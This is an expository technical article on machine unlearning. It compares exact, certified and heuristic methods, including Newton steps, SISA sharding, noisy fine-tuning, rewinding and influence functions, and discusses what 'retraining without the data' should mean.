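# What machine unlearning should aim for when models come from real training pipelines

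## What does it mean to remove a training example's influence?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained machine-learning model so that chosen pieces of its training data no longer affect it. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang observed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that online services may delete a user's raw data on request but keep everything they have computed from it, including trained models. The most direct solution is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but this can take weeks and cost millions (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, *Remember What You Want to Forget*, 2021). Most researchers therefore look for faster, less expensive ways to get the same result, and they judge these methods by comparison with retraining. That comparison assumes that "train again without the data" refers to something definite.

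### Data, training and settings

A dataset D is a collection of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. For an image classifier, each example is an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, such as a photograph and the word "cat". A training algorithm A takes a dataset and returns a model A(D), which in practice is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Most unlearning theory works with a simple picture of what A does, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ(z, θ) scores how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z, and A picks the θ with the lowest average loss over D. Practitioners usually add a penalty π(θ) that discourages extreme parameters, so that A minimises

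(1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + λ · π(θ).

The hyperparameter λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed outside the minimisation, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. To choose λ, engineers often hold back some examples as a validation set, train with several values, and keep the value whose model does best on that set. In cross-validation, every example takes a turn in the validation set. Data can therefore shape a model through both the loss and the choice of hyperparameters.

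The forget set F contains the training examples whose influence someone wants gone, and the retain set D\F is everything else. People ask for removal for several reasons:

- Participants in a study may withdraw consent, as in the UK Biobank email with which Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, opened their paper: it told one of them that some participants no longer wanted their records used.
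- Data may turn out to be wrong, or an attacker may have planted it to mislead the model.
- Rights holders may dispute a developer's use of their copyrighted work.
- Developers may want a model without knowledge that helps someone build a weapon, although here the aim is often to remove a whole concept and not a list of examples.

### Influence as a difference between two worlds

What would it mean for one example to have influenced a model? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied a definition while working on another problem, namely why accurate models fit even the oddest of their training examples. The memorisation score of example i is

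mem(A, D, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from A(D)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from A(D\zᵢ)].

The score uses probabilities because training is usually random. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. To estimate the score, one would train many models on all of D and many without example i, find the share of each group that gives xᵢ its recorded label, and subtract the second share from the first. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

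*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates a high score with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". If 95 of 100 models trained with this example answer "chair", and none of 100 models trained without it do, the score is 0.95. For an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat, 99 of 100 models might answer correctly when trained with it and 98 of 100 when trained without it. The score is then only 0.01, because models trained without the photograph can still learn to recognise cats from thousands of other cat pictures.

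A model trained without the ordinary photograph will therefore still classify it as a cat, and so should a model from which a developer has successfully removed the photograph's influence. This confuses people because "forgetting" suggests that the model should fail on the forgotten examples. Adjusting the model until it failed on that photograph would make it less like a model trained without the photograph. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim as removing only the additional knowledge that comes from training on the forget set.

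High scores occur mostly on rare examples. If a dataset holds a single picture of an unusual bird species, nothing else in the data teaches the label, and a model can get it right only by memorising it. Feldman argues that an accurate learner has to memorise such examples. A learner can't tell from one sample whether it is an outlier or a member of a rare but real group that makes up around 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples. In data with many such groups, a learner that ignores them all loses a good deal of accuracy. For unlearning, this means that the records whose removal changes a model most will tend to be the unusual ones, which are often also the ones that identify a person.

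The score is a limited measure of what deletion must undo. It considers only one example at a time. If the dataset contains the mislabelled cat twice, each copy scores close to zero because the model still learns "chair" from the other copy, but removing both changes the prediction. The score also measures only the prediction on the deleted example, although an example can change predictions on other inputs. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare the whole model with the counterfactual target, which is the model, or the distribution of models, that would have resulted without the forget set.

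### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

Cao and Yang gave the first version of the standard, which they called "completeness". Unlearning is complete if, for every possible input, the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a system retrained from scratch. The predictions must match but need not be correct. In experiments, they measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems' predictions matched. If the learning algorithm is random, the unlearned system has to match only one of the systems that retraining could have produced.

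That last allowance is generous. Imagine a procedure that always picks, out of all the models retraining could yield, the one closest to the original. Every output is a possible retrained model, yet the choice still depends on the data that was supposed to go. Ginart and colleagues closed the gap by comparing distributions. If R is the deletion procedure, they require that

R(D, A(D), i) and A(D\zᵢ) have the same distribution,

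for every dataset and every example. Run each side many times with fresh seeds, and every kind of model must turn up equally often on both. This is exact unlearning.

For some models, removing an example's influence takes almost no computation. With the loss (w − z)², the ERM solution for a list of numbers is their average. Sekhari and colleagues use this case to show that a number can be deleted using the average, without the rest of the list. For example, the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 is 6. To delete the 10, we multiply 6 by 5 to recover the total of 30, subtract 10, and divide by 4. The result is 5, the same as retraining on the other four numbers. Cao and Yang built their method on the same idea, rewriting learning algorithms so that they use the data only through a small number of sums.

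A neural network offers no such shortcut, and researchers have mostly settled for being close to the retrained model. They borrowed their notion of closeness from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Let U(A(D), F) be the output of an unlearning procedure, which may also use the stored data. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

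Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D\F) ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[A(D\F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] + δ.

The definition requires unlearning to produce models with any given property about as often as retraining does. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two frequencies, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.00001, and S is the set of models that would reject a particular loan application. If 20% of retrained models would reject it, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must do so. At ε = 1 the permitted range is 7.4% to 54.4%, a far weaker guarantee. The δ matters most for properties that retraining would never produce, each of which an unlearned model may have with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Retraining itself satisfies both inequalities with ε and δ at zero.

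Numerical closeness to the retrained parameters is too weak a goal, because even a small remaining difference can reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) show this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* with a small linear model, where each training example has one input feature that no other example has. With the usual penalty on large weights, the weight for feature i is non-zero if example i was in the data and exactly zero if it was not. If a removal method shrinks this weight from 3 to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can still tell that the example was there.

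Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the inequalities hold for stated values of ε and δ. Researchers typically get this proof by adding random noise to mask a small leftover error. Heuristic unlearning changes a model to reduce the influence of data without such a proof. A common heuristic for language models is to continue training the model to raise its loss on the forget set until it stops producing that text.

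A heuristic without a proof may still produce a model close to the retrained one. But many methods called unlearning were never designed to approximate that model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that research on language models now applies "unlearning" to training a model to refuse questions, overwriting one fact with another, and filtering outputs. A model that refuses every question about the forgotten material gets a perfect score on a test that penalizes correct answers, but a model retrained without that material might well answer some of the questions correctly. Yoon, Jun and No would reserve the word for methods that use retraining on D\F as their reference.

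### Two different reference distributions

The inequalities above compare the unlearned model with A(D\F), the retrained model itself. Guo and colleagues define certified removal this way, for one deleted example at a time. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) makes the same comparison for a long sequence of additions and deletions. It also separates the developer's private model from the public one with a publishing step, which can add noise, and its guarantee compares the published result of unlearning with the published result of retraining.

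Sekhari and colleagues changed the reference. Their procedure U receives the forget set, the trained model and a small store of statistics T(D), such as an average, instead of the full dataset. They then require (ε, δ)-closeness between

U(F, A(D), T(D)) and U(∅, A(D\F), T(D\F)).

On the right, someone retrains without F and then runs the unlearning procedure anyway, with an empty request.

Running U on both sides lets the noise come from U, so A can stay as it is. Suppose instead that the reference is A(D\F) and that A is deterministic, so A(D\F) is one specific model. Let S be every model except that one. Retraining lands in S with probability zero, so by the first inequality unlearning may land there with probability at most δ. Unlearning would have to produce exactly the retrained model almost every time, which a procedure that hides its errors under noise cannot do. With A(D\F) as the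 reference, then, the training algorithm has to be random as well, and the noise lowers the model's accuracy even if nobody ever requests a deletion. The two references coincide whenever U, given nothing to delete, returns the model unchanged.

This freedom allows a procedure to satisfy the definition without producing a useful model. Suppose U ignores its inputs and always outputs a model whose weights are all zero. Both sides of the comparison are the all-zero model with certainty, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for every dataset and every forget set. It has surely removed the influence of F, along with that of everything else. The same procedure fails when the reference is A(D\F), because unlearning produces the all-zero model with probability one and retraining a useful model practically never does, so the first inequality holds only if δ is about one.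 A good unlearned model therefore has to be roughly as useful as whatever A produces when the reference is the retrained model, but a definition that uses U's own output as the reference needs a separate condition to ensure usefulness.

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of examples that a procedure can unlearn, in the worst case, while its expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. This differs from staying close to retraining, because retraining can itself produce an inaccurate model. They give the example of estimating the average of fair coin flips. If an adversary chooses which flips to delete from a set of 1,000 with 500 heads, and deletes 100 heads, exact unlearning returns 400/900, or 0.44, while the true average is 0.5. The excess squared error passes 0.01 at the 167th such deletion, even though the unlearning is exact, because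 the remaining data is misleading.

### Does A stop at the optimiser?

Every definition so far takes the training algorithm A as given. Ginart and colleagues let A be any algorithm, random or not, that maps a dataset to a model. Neel and colleagues narrow it to empirical risk minimization (ERM) with the same loss function before and after deletion, and Guo and colleagues likewise keep the penalty strength λ fixed in their analysis. Neither analysis covers how such settings were chosen.

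Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) point out in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that few people minimise an objective without first tuning hyperparameters, commonly by cross-validation on the same examples that users may later ask them to delete. They end the paper by asking what it means to delete data from a machine-learning pipeline. The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a released model: collecting and filtering the data, constructing features, the training stages, and the tuning and selection around them. It can also include older models. Neel and colleagues concede in a footnote that deleting a record may not protect future models from its influence if developers use models trained before the deletion as inputs to later ones.

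"Retrain without F" can mean two things. In fixed-setting retraining, the developer trains on the retain set but keeps every hyperparameter and pipeline decision made with the full data. In a full-pipeline rerun, the developer trains on the retain set and remakes every decision that depended on the data.

The malware detector Zozzle, one of the systems Cao and Yang used to test their method, shows the difference. Zozzle first scores many features of JavaScript programs by how well each separates malicious from harmless code and keeps the best ones. It then fits a simple statistical classifier to those features. Suppose an operator wants to remove crafted samples that an attacker slipped into the training data. Fixed-setting retraining refits the classifier on the clean samples but keeps the old list of features, while a full-pipeline rerun scores the features again before refitting. Cao and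 Yang did the equivalent of the rerun by updating stored counts, and found that the new list was very similar to the old one, with a couple of features dropped and added.

Even a couple of features can matter, because the attack they had built against Zozzle worked partly by misleading the feature selection. An operator who kept the old feature list would have a classifier fitted only to clean data but using features the attacker had helped choose. That classifier is exactly the counterfactual target if A means only the fitting step, but it still carries the attacker's influence if A means the whole pipeline.

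## How do certified methods reach the retrained model, and what do they assume?

Researchers who prove guarantees for unlearning mostly take A to mean the fitting step alone. The mathematics is simplest when fitting finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, because a short calculation then predicts how that point moves when some examples are removed. A neural network's loss has no single lowest point, so the methods that cover neural networks need more noise or more computation, or use a weaker reference.

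### The Newton step

Take ERM with the penalty ½‖θ‖², and multiply the objective by n, which does not change where its minimum lies. The training loss is then

L(θ; D) = Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + (λn/2) · ‖θ‖².

If ℓ is convex, the penalty makes L strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, θ*. The slope of L at θ* is zero. That slope is the sum of a part from the retain set and a part from the forget set, so the two parts cancel. Taking away the forget set leaves a slope of −Δ, where

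Δ = Σ over z in F of [∇ℓ(z, θ*) + λθ*].

Δ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted points, including each point's share of the penalty, evaluated at the trained model. Computing it takes only the trained model and the deleted points.

The slope alone does not show how far away the new minimum is. For that we need the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss at θ*, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. A quadratic bowl with slope −Δ and curvature H has its minimum a distance H⁻¹Δ away, at

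θ* + H⁻¹Δ.

Moving there is called a Newton step, and Guo and colleagues use it as their removal method.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with this penalty, gives a small example. Suppose a model predicts y as w·x, the loss is ½(wx − y)², λ is 1, and the three data points (x, y) are (2, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 10). The minimum is at w = Σxy / (Σx² + λn) = 50/20 = 2.5. If we delete (3, 10), its loss gradient at w = 2.5 is (7.5 − 10) · 3 = −7.5 and its share of the penalty gradient is 2.5, so Δ = −5. The curvature of the retained loss is 4 + 4 + 2λ = 10. The Newton step gives 2.5 − 5/10 = 2, which matches the 20/10 = 2 from retraining on the other two points.

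The Newton step matches retraining exactly for a squared loss because that loss is quadratic. Guo and colleagues can therefore certify removal from least-squares models with ε = 0 and no noise. With other losses, such as the logistic loss common in classification, the curvature varies with the parameters. Deleting m of n points moves the minimum a distance of order m/n, and the curvature changes by the same order over that distance. The Newton step does not account for this change, so its error is of order m²/n². The constant in front can be large. Guo and colleagues' bound on the slope that remains after the step grows as 1/λ², so a penalty ten times weaker makes the bound a hundred times larger.

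### Hiding the leftover error

A small error can still give a deleted example away, so the developer has to cover it with noise. Sekhari and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the parameters after the step. If the unlearned and retrained parameters are never more than a distance r apart, noise with standard deviation

σ = r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

in every coordinate is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning when ε is at most 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times r.

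Guo and colleagues add their noise earlier, by putting a random term b·θ into the training loss, with b drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If the Newton step leaves the retained loss with a small slope u instead of zero, the resulting parameters exactly minimize the retained loss with b − u in place of b. As long as u is short compared with σ, the standard deviation of b, an observer can hardly tell whether the developer drew b or b − u. Each removal adds to the leftover slope, and once the bound on the total exceeds σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the developer has to retrain from scratch with a fresh b.

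Making removal certifiable lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% on a million photographs of scenes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. This loss occurs during training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. The classifier could then handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. One removal took 0.48 seconds, and retraining took 124 seconds. However, the classifier used features from a large network trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not cover those images.

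The same paper connects removal to memorisation. In a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest Newton steps to remove, and typical digits were the easiest to remove. A budget that lasts for thousands of ordinary deletions will run out sooner if the people who ask for deletion have unusual data.

### Cheaper steps and longer ones

Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations for a model with d parameters, and H changes with every deletion. Suriyakumar and Wilson instead use the infinitesimal jackknife, an old statistical approximation that keeps using the curvature matrix of the full training set. They invert that matrix once, and each deletion then takes on the order of d² operations. A variant also handles penalties with sharp corners, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, for which the ordinary Newton step is not defined.

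The error of the shortcut is still of order m²/n². In the three-point example, using the full-data curvature of 20 in place of 10 moves w only to 2.25, a poor result because the deletion removed a third of the data. With a hundred copies of each point, deleting one copy of (3, 10) moves the exact solution from 2.5 to 2.497487. The shortcut gives 2.4975, an error of about 0.0000126. If that error were the proved worst case, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00006 would hide it at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A developer who skipped the step and tried to hide the whole shift of 0.0025 would need noise 200 times larger.

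A single step is accurate only when the old and new minima are close. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, repeat a modified Newton step until the model is near the new minimum, so their proof also covers forget sets that move the model a long way. They add less noise in the directions that the retained examples constrain. They also prove that the two minima are close when the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well, as it does for the ordinary cat photograph but not the mislabelled one. Their convergence proof applies only to linear models such as logistic regression, and it assumes that the method starts from the exact minimum.

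### How many examples can a developer delete?

Deletion capacity turns these error bounds into a count of worst-case deletions. Suriyakumar and Wilson show that their method matches the lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for the Newton step. For a strongly convex loss it is a constant times

n · √ε / (d · ln(1/δ))^(1/4).

The alternative is to train the model with differential privacy, so that no example affects it much, and leave it unchanged when deletion requests arrive. Sekhari and colleagues could guarantee this approach a deletion capacity of only about n · ε / √(d · ln(e^ε/δ)). If we ignore constants and logarithms and set ε to 1, then for a model with 10,000 parameters the Newton step can delete about a tenth of the data, compared with about a hundredth for the private model.

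*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) proved matching upper and lower bounds for methods that rely on differential privacy. Sekhari and colleagues had left open whether the capacity must shrink as the number of parameters grows. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) showed that it need not, at least when the forget set resembles the rest of the data. In that case, they achieved a capacity of order n · √α for a tolerated loss of α, whatever the number of parameters.

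No method can do better than a fixed fraction of n in the worst case, even with full access to the retained data, for the same reason as in the coin-flip example.

### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) avoids approximation by changing how the model is trained. In its method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer splits the data at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. The 20 models classify a new input by vote. Because the models exchange no information during training, each training example influences only one of them, and the developer can delete an example by retraining only that model.

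Slicing shortens the retraining further. The developer adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the model's parameters before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last save made before the deleted example appeared. Since that save doesn't depend on the example, the result has exactly the distribution that SISA training on the retain set would produce. This holds for neural networks as well as convex models.

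With S shards and R slices, the best possible speed-up for one request is S(R + 1)/2, or 510 times for 20 shards and 50 slices. Several requests together soon use this up, because they land on different shards: 18 random requests hit about 12 of the 20. With these settings, Bourtoule and colleagues measured the following:

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
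| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions. Accuracy fell so far because each model was trained on only a twentieth of a dataset that already has few examples per class. Starting every model from pretrained weights reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee again excludes the pretraining data. Sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. It also takes more storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices require 1,000 saved models.

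Bourtoule and colleagues get an exact guarantee by choosing a different training algorithm A. After a deletion, SISA produces what it would have produced without the deleted data, which may be a worse model than the single network the developer would otherwise have built. They specify that their baseline retrains from scratch, "keeping all other training hyperparameters the same". They also tried training a further model to weight the votes, but decided that the modest gain did not justify a component that deletions would also affect.

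### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

SISA cannot help a developer who has already trained one large network on all the data. The Newton step does not apply to such a network either, because its loss has many minima and flat stretches, training often stops before reaching a minimum, and H may have no usable inverse.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do without minima altogether. Their main algorithm has three stages:

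1. Shrink the weights, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀.
2. Take T training steps on the retain set. In each one, cap the length of the gradient at C₁, apply weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little), and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
3. Stop adding noise and fine-tune normally on the retain set.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the original model and one from the retrained model. After the first stage the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs then use only retained data. The cap on the gradients limits how quickly they can drift apart, and every dose of noise makes it harder to tell which run produced a given set of weights. Without weight decay, and with learning rate γ, the variance of the noise at each step has to be

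σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)².

More steps allow less noise per step, up to T = C₀/(γC₁). The third stage cannot weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forget set. The original model can come from any training algorithm, and its loss need not be convex or smooth. The reference distribution is the one Sekhari and colleagues use, not the retrained model.

In one test, Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, from a network with 20,000 parameters, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy unlearning steps destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered it somewhat faster than retraining did, reaching 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data instead of 18, and 50% after 23 instead of 30. When they trained and unlearned only the last few layers of a larger, publicly pretrained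 network, unlearning had almost no speed advantage over retraining, reaching 60% accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 after 32 passes instead of 34.

They interpret the quick recovery as a sign that useful information from the original training survives the noise. The settings they report for one run make this unlikely. With a weight decay of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step halved the weights, so after 30 steps the direct contribution of the original weights had shrunk to about a billionth of its initial size. Each step also added noise of 0.25 to each of the 20,000 weights. That noise has a total length of about 35, while the whole original model had a length of at most 20 after the first stage.

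Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general reason to expect this. Suppose that T noisy steps from the trained model reliably gave an accurate model much sooner than retraining could. The guarantee covers every starting point within the allowed length, so the same T steps from random weights would have to give nearly the same results, which would itself be a faster way to retrain. A certificate that covers every starting point therefore can't guarantee both good accuracy and a large speedup over retraining, at least when ε is small enough to force the results from different starting points to be close.

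"Retrain without F" is ambiguous about which hyperparameters to use, but a guarantee that covers every starting point holds for any of them. The developer only has to avoid using the forget set when choosing the settings for the noisy steps and the later fine-tuning.

### Noise in one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich change the procedure in two ways. First, they divide the weight space into k mutually perpendicular blocks and run the noisy steps on one block at a time, holding the others fixed. Each active coordinate receives as much noise as before, but only 1/k of the coordinates are active at once, so each step does less damage.

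Second, they replace the worst-case limit 2C₀ with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are. They train ten pairs of models with the same initial weights, seeds and data order. One model in each pair trains on the full data, and the other trains with some examples replaced by retained ones. The estimate is a conservative value of the ten distances, such as a high quantile. The certificate therefore assumes that the true distance is no larger than this estimate, but ten pairs provide little evidence about the one-in-100,000 failures that a δ of 0.00001 is supposed to cover. The estimate also limits the guarantee to fixed-setting retraining, because both models in a pair use the same hyperparameters.

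On CIFAR-10, ordinary noisy fine-tuning cut the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image model, from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of further training did not restore it. Dolgova and Stich report that with four blocks and δ = 0.00001, accuracy fell to 42% and recovered to 90% at ε = 50, and fell to 21% and recovered to 89% at ε = 30.

Those values of ε are very large. Since e³⁰ is about 10 trillion, the first inequality would still hold if unlearning always produced a kind of model that retraining produces once in 10 trillion runs. For ResNet-18, another common image network, ε was 165,000, which makes e^ε a number with more than 71,000 digits. The average accuracy after deleting a whole class was 83.8%, compared with 85.3% for retraining, but the certificate rules out practically nothing. One likely reason ε was so much larger for ResNet-18 than for ViT-Tiny is that its original and retrained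 versions were farther apart. The estimated distance between them was 50, compared with 0.25 for ViT-Tiny, which started from public pretrained weights.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Both kinds of noisy fine-tuning certify that the unlearned model is close to a retrained model that has also gone through the noisy procedure. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, call this a weaker form of certified unlearning. Their target is the retrained model with noise added only once, at the end. The original model gets the same amount of noise before release, so A includes the noise.

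Their preferred algorithm trains for T steps and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. When a request arrives, the developer returns to the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise. Unlike a SISA checkpoint, this one has already been trained on the forget set. Rewinding helps because it undoes the last K steps on the full data. Each step on the full data moves the model slightly off the path it would have followed on the retain set, and on a non-convex loss these deviations can grow exponentially.

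The proof matches up the random choices in the two training runs as closely as possible and bounds the expected distance between the results by

Σ = (2Gm / nL) · [(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K].

Here η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient any example can produce, and L is the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. The developer must know both G and L. At K = T the bound is zero, because rewinding all the way is the same as retraining. For convex losses, the bound grows only in proportion to T − K. For strongly convex losses, at a fixed level of noise, the number of steps to repeat stays limited however long the original training was. Mu and Klabjan can certify the alternative, descending from the final model as Neel and colleagues do, only for strongly convex losses.

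For real networks, the formula can require a lot of noise. Mu and Klabjan tested it on a network that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will stay longer than a week. With the constants they report, removing 1% of the data and repeating 14% of the training steps gives a distance bound of about 19. Their training procedure already keeps the weights within a distance of 10 from zero, so any two models are at most 20 apart even without the formula. The bound also holds only on average. A guarantee that fails with probability at most δ requires dividing the bound by δ, which multiplies the noise by 100,000 when δ = 0.00001.

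Their comparison of methods uses ε = 10,000,000 and δ = 0.2, although they state the theorem only for ε up to 1. They measure AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random long-stay patient above a random short-stay one. On test data, AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.717 when they repeated 14% of the steps and to 0.723 when they repeated 35%. Retraining gave 0.732. They count lower scores on the forget set as a sign of successful unlearning, and rewinding lowered them from 0.753 to between 0.719 and 0.726. But the retrained model scored 0.752 there, so by this measure rewinding with noise moved the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

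### Which assumptions does each method need?

Nearly all of these methods need the retained data when a request arrives. Some developers no longer have it and want to unlearn using only the trained model and the examples to forget. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that this is not always possible, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. Suppose the model is a median. The lists 1, 5, 9 and 4, 5, 9 both have the median 5. If someone deletes the 9, the first list should give 3 and the second 4.5, but a developer who has only the median and the deleted 9 can't tell which is right. The infinitesimal jackknife can work without the retained data only because the developer has stored the curvature in advance.

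The table below lists what each guarantee requires. The row on hyperparameters matters most in practice, because Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that the approximate methods known in 2022 can fail when developers have tuned hyperparameters by cross-validation. The last row covers people who look at one unlearned model before deciding what to delete next.

| Assumption | Newton step | Infinitesimal jackknife | SISA | Noisy fine-tuning | Block-wise noise | Rewinding |
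|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss has a unique minimum | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Training reached that minimum | Yes | Very nearly | No | No | No | No |
| Retraining would use the same hyperparameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer knows how fast gradients or curvature can change | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The developer has an estimate of the distance to the retrained model | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
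| The retained data is available | Yes | No, if the curvature is stored | Yes, for the affected shard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requests do not depend on earlier unlearned models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

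## Which retrained model is meant when training is random and stops early?

In the ridge regression example, only one model could count as "the model retrained without F". Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well. According to *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025), the definition of the retrained model must be refined in that case to be meaningful.

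A model with two weights shows why. It predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no penalty on the weights, and trains on two examples: inputs (1, 1) with y = 2, and inputs (1, 0) with y = 3. Only the weights (3, −1) fit both. If we delete the second example, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the remaining one, and gradient descent moves to the nearest such pair from wherever it starts. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), which predicts 1 for the deleted example. From the original weights it does not move, because they already add up to 2, so the prediction stays at 3. Both results minimise the loss on the retained example, but the second keeps the full effect of the deleted one.

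The retrained model also varies with the random seed and with when engineers stop training, which they often do early to save computation or avoid overfitting. Even a fixed seed may not reproduce the same weights, because computers round every sum, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips and software versions can add in different orders, and thousands of training steps can amplify the difference.

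### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions are a tool from robust statistics for estimating the effect of deleting an example without retraining. For an example z, the estimate is

θ(without z) ≈ θ* + (1/n) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*),

where H is now the Hessian of the average loss over all n examples. This is the same first-order approximation as the infinitesimal jackknife. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the predicted change in that loss. The derivation needs the same assumptions as the Newton step. For networks, practitioners use a better-behaved approximation to H, add a damping term λ to its diagonal to make it invertible, and solve the resulting equations only roughly.

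In the two-weight example, the formula predicts no change. The model fits the deleted example perfectly, so the gradient there is zero.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between training from fresh initial weights and continuing from the trained model. It accounts for the whole discrepancy in the two-weight example.
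- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. If we continue training without z, the weights move largely because they are getting more training, whether or not z is there.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved path with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

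In networks ranging from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts were much larger than the other two. Bae and colleagues call them gaps and not errors, because they separate the answers to different questions. They then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) · ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖².

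Here θˢ is the weights when training stopped, f(x, θ) is the model's prediction, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction is from the old one. For the squared loss ½(y − t)², D is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data where they were, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to θˢ. Without the second term, θˢ is a minimum of this objective no matter how early training stopped.

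To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the change in test loss predicted by influence functions and the change produced by each of three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
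| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining are noisy because they come from only 20 deletions per network. The perceptron's correlation of −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme cases, since its rank correlation was 0.01. The agreement with the PBRF is much harder to attribute to chance.

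*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as the quantity to estimate in large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as a classical remedy for the original formula's poor performance. Bae and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. The PBRF is a poor target for deletion because it preserves the model's predictions on retained examples, including what the model learned about them from the forget set. If a mislabelled cat has led a half-trained model to classify a similar, retained cat as a chair, the first term penalises any correction.

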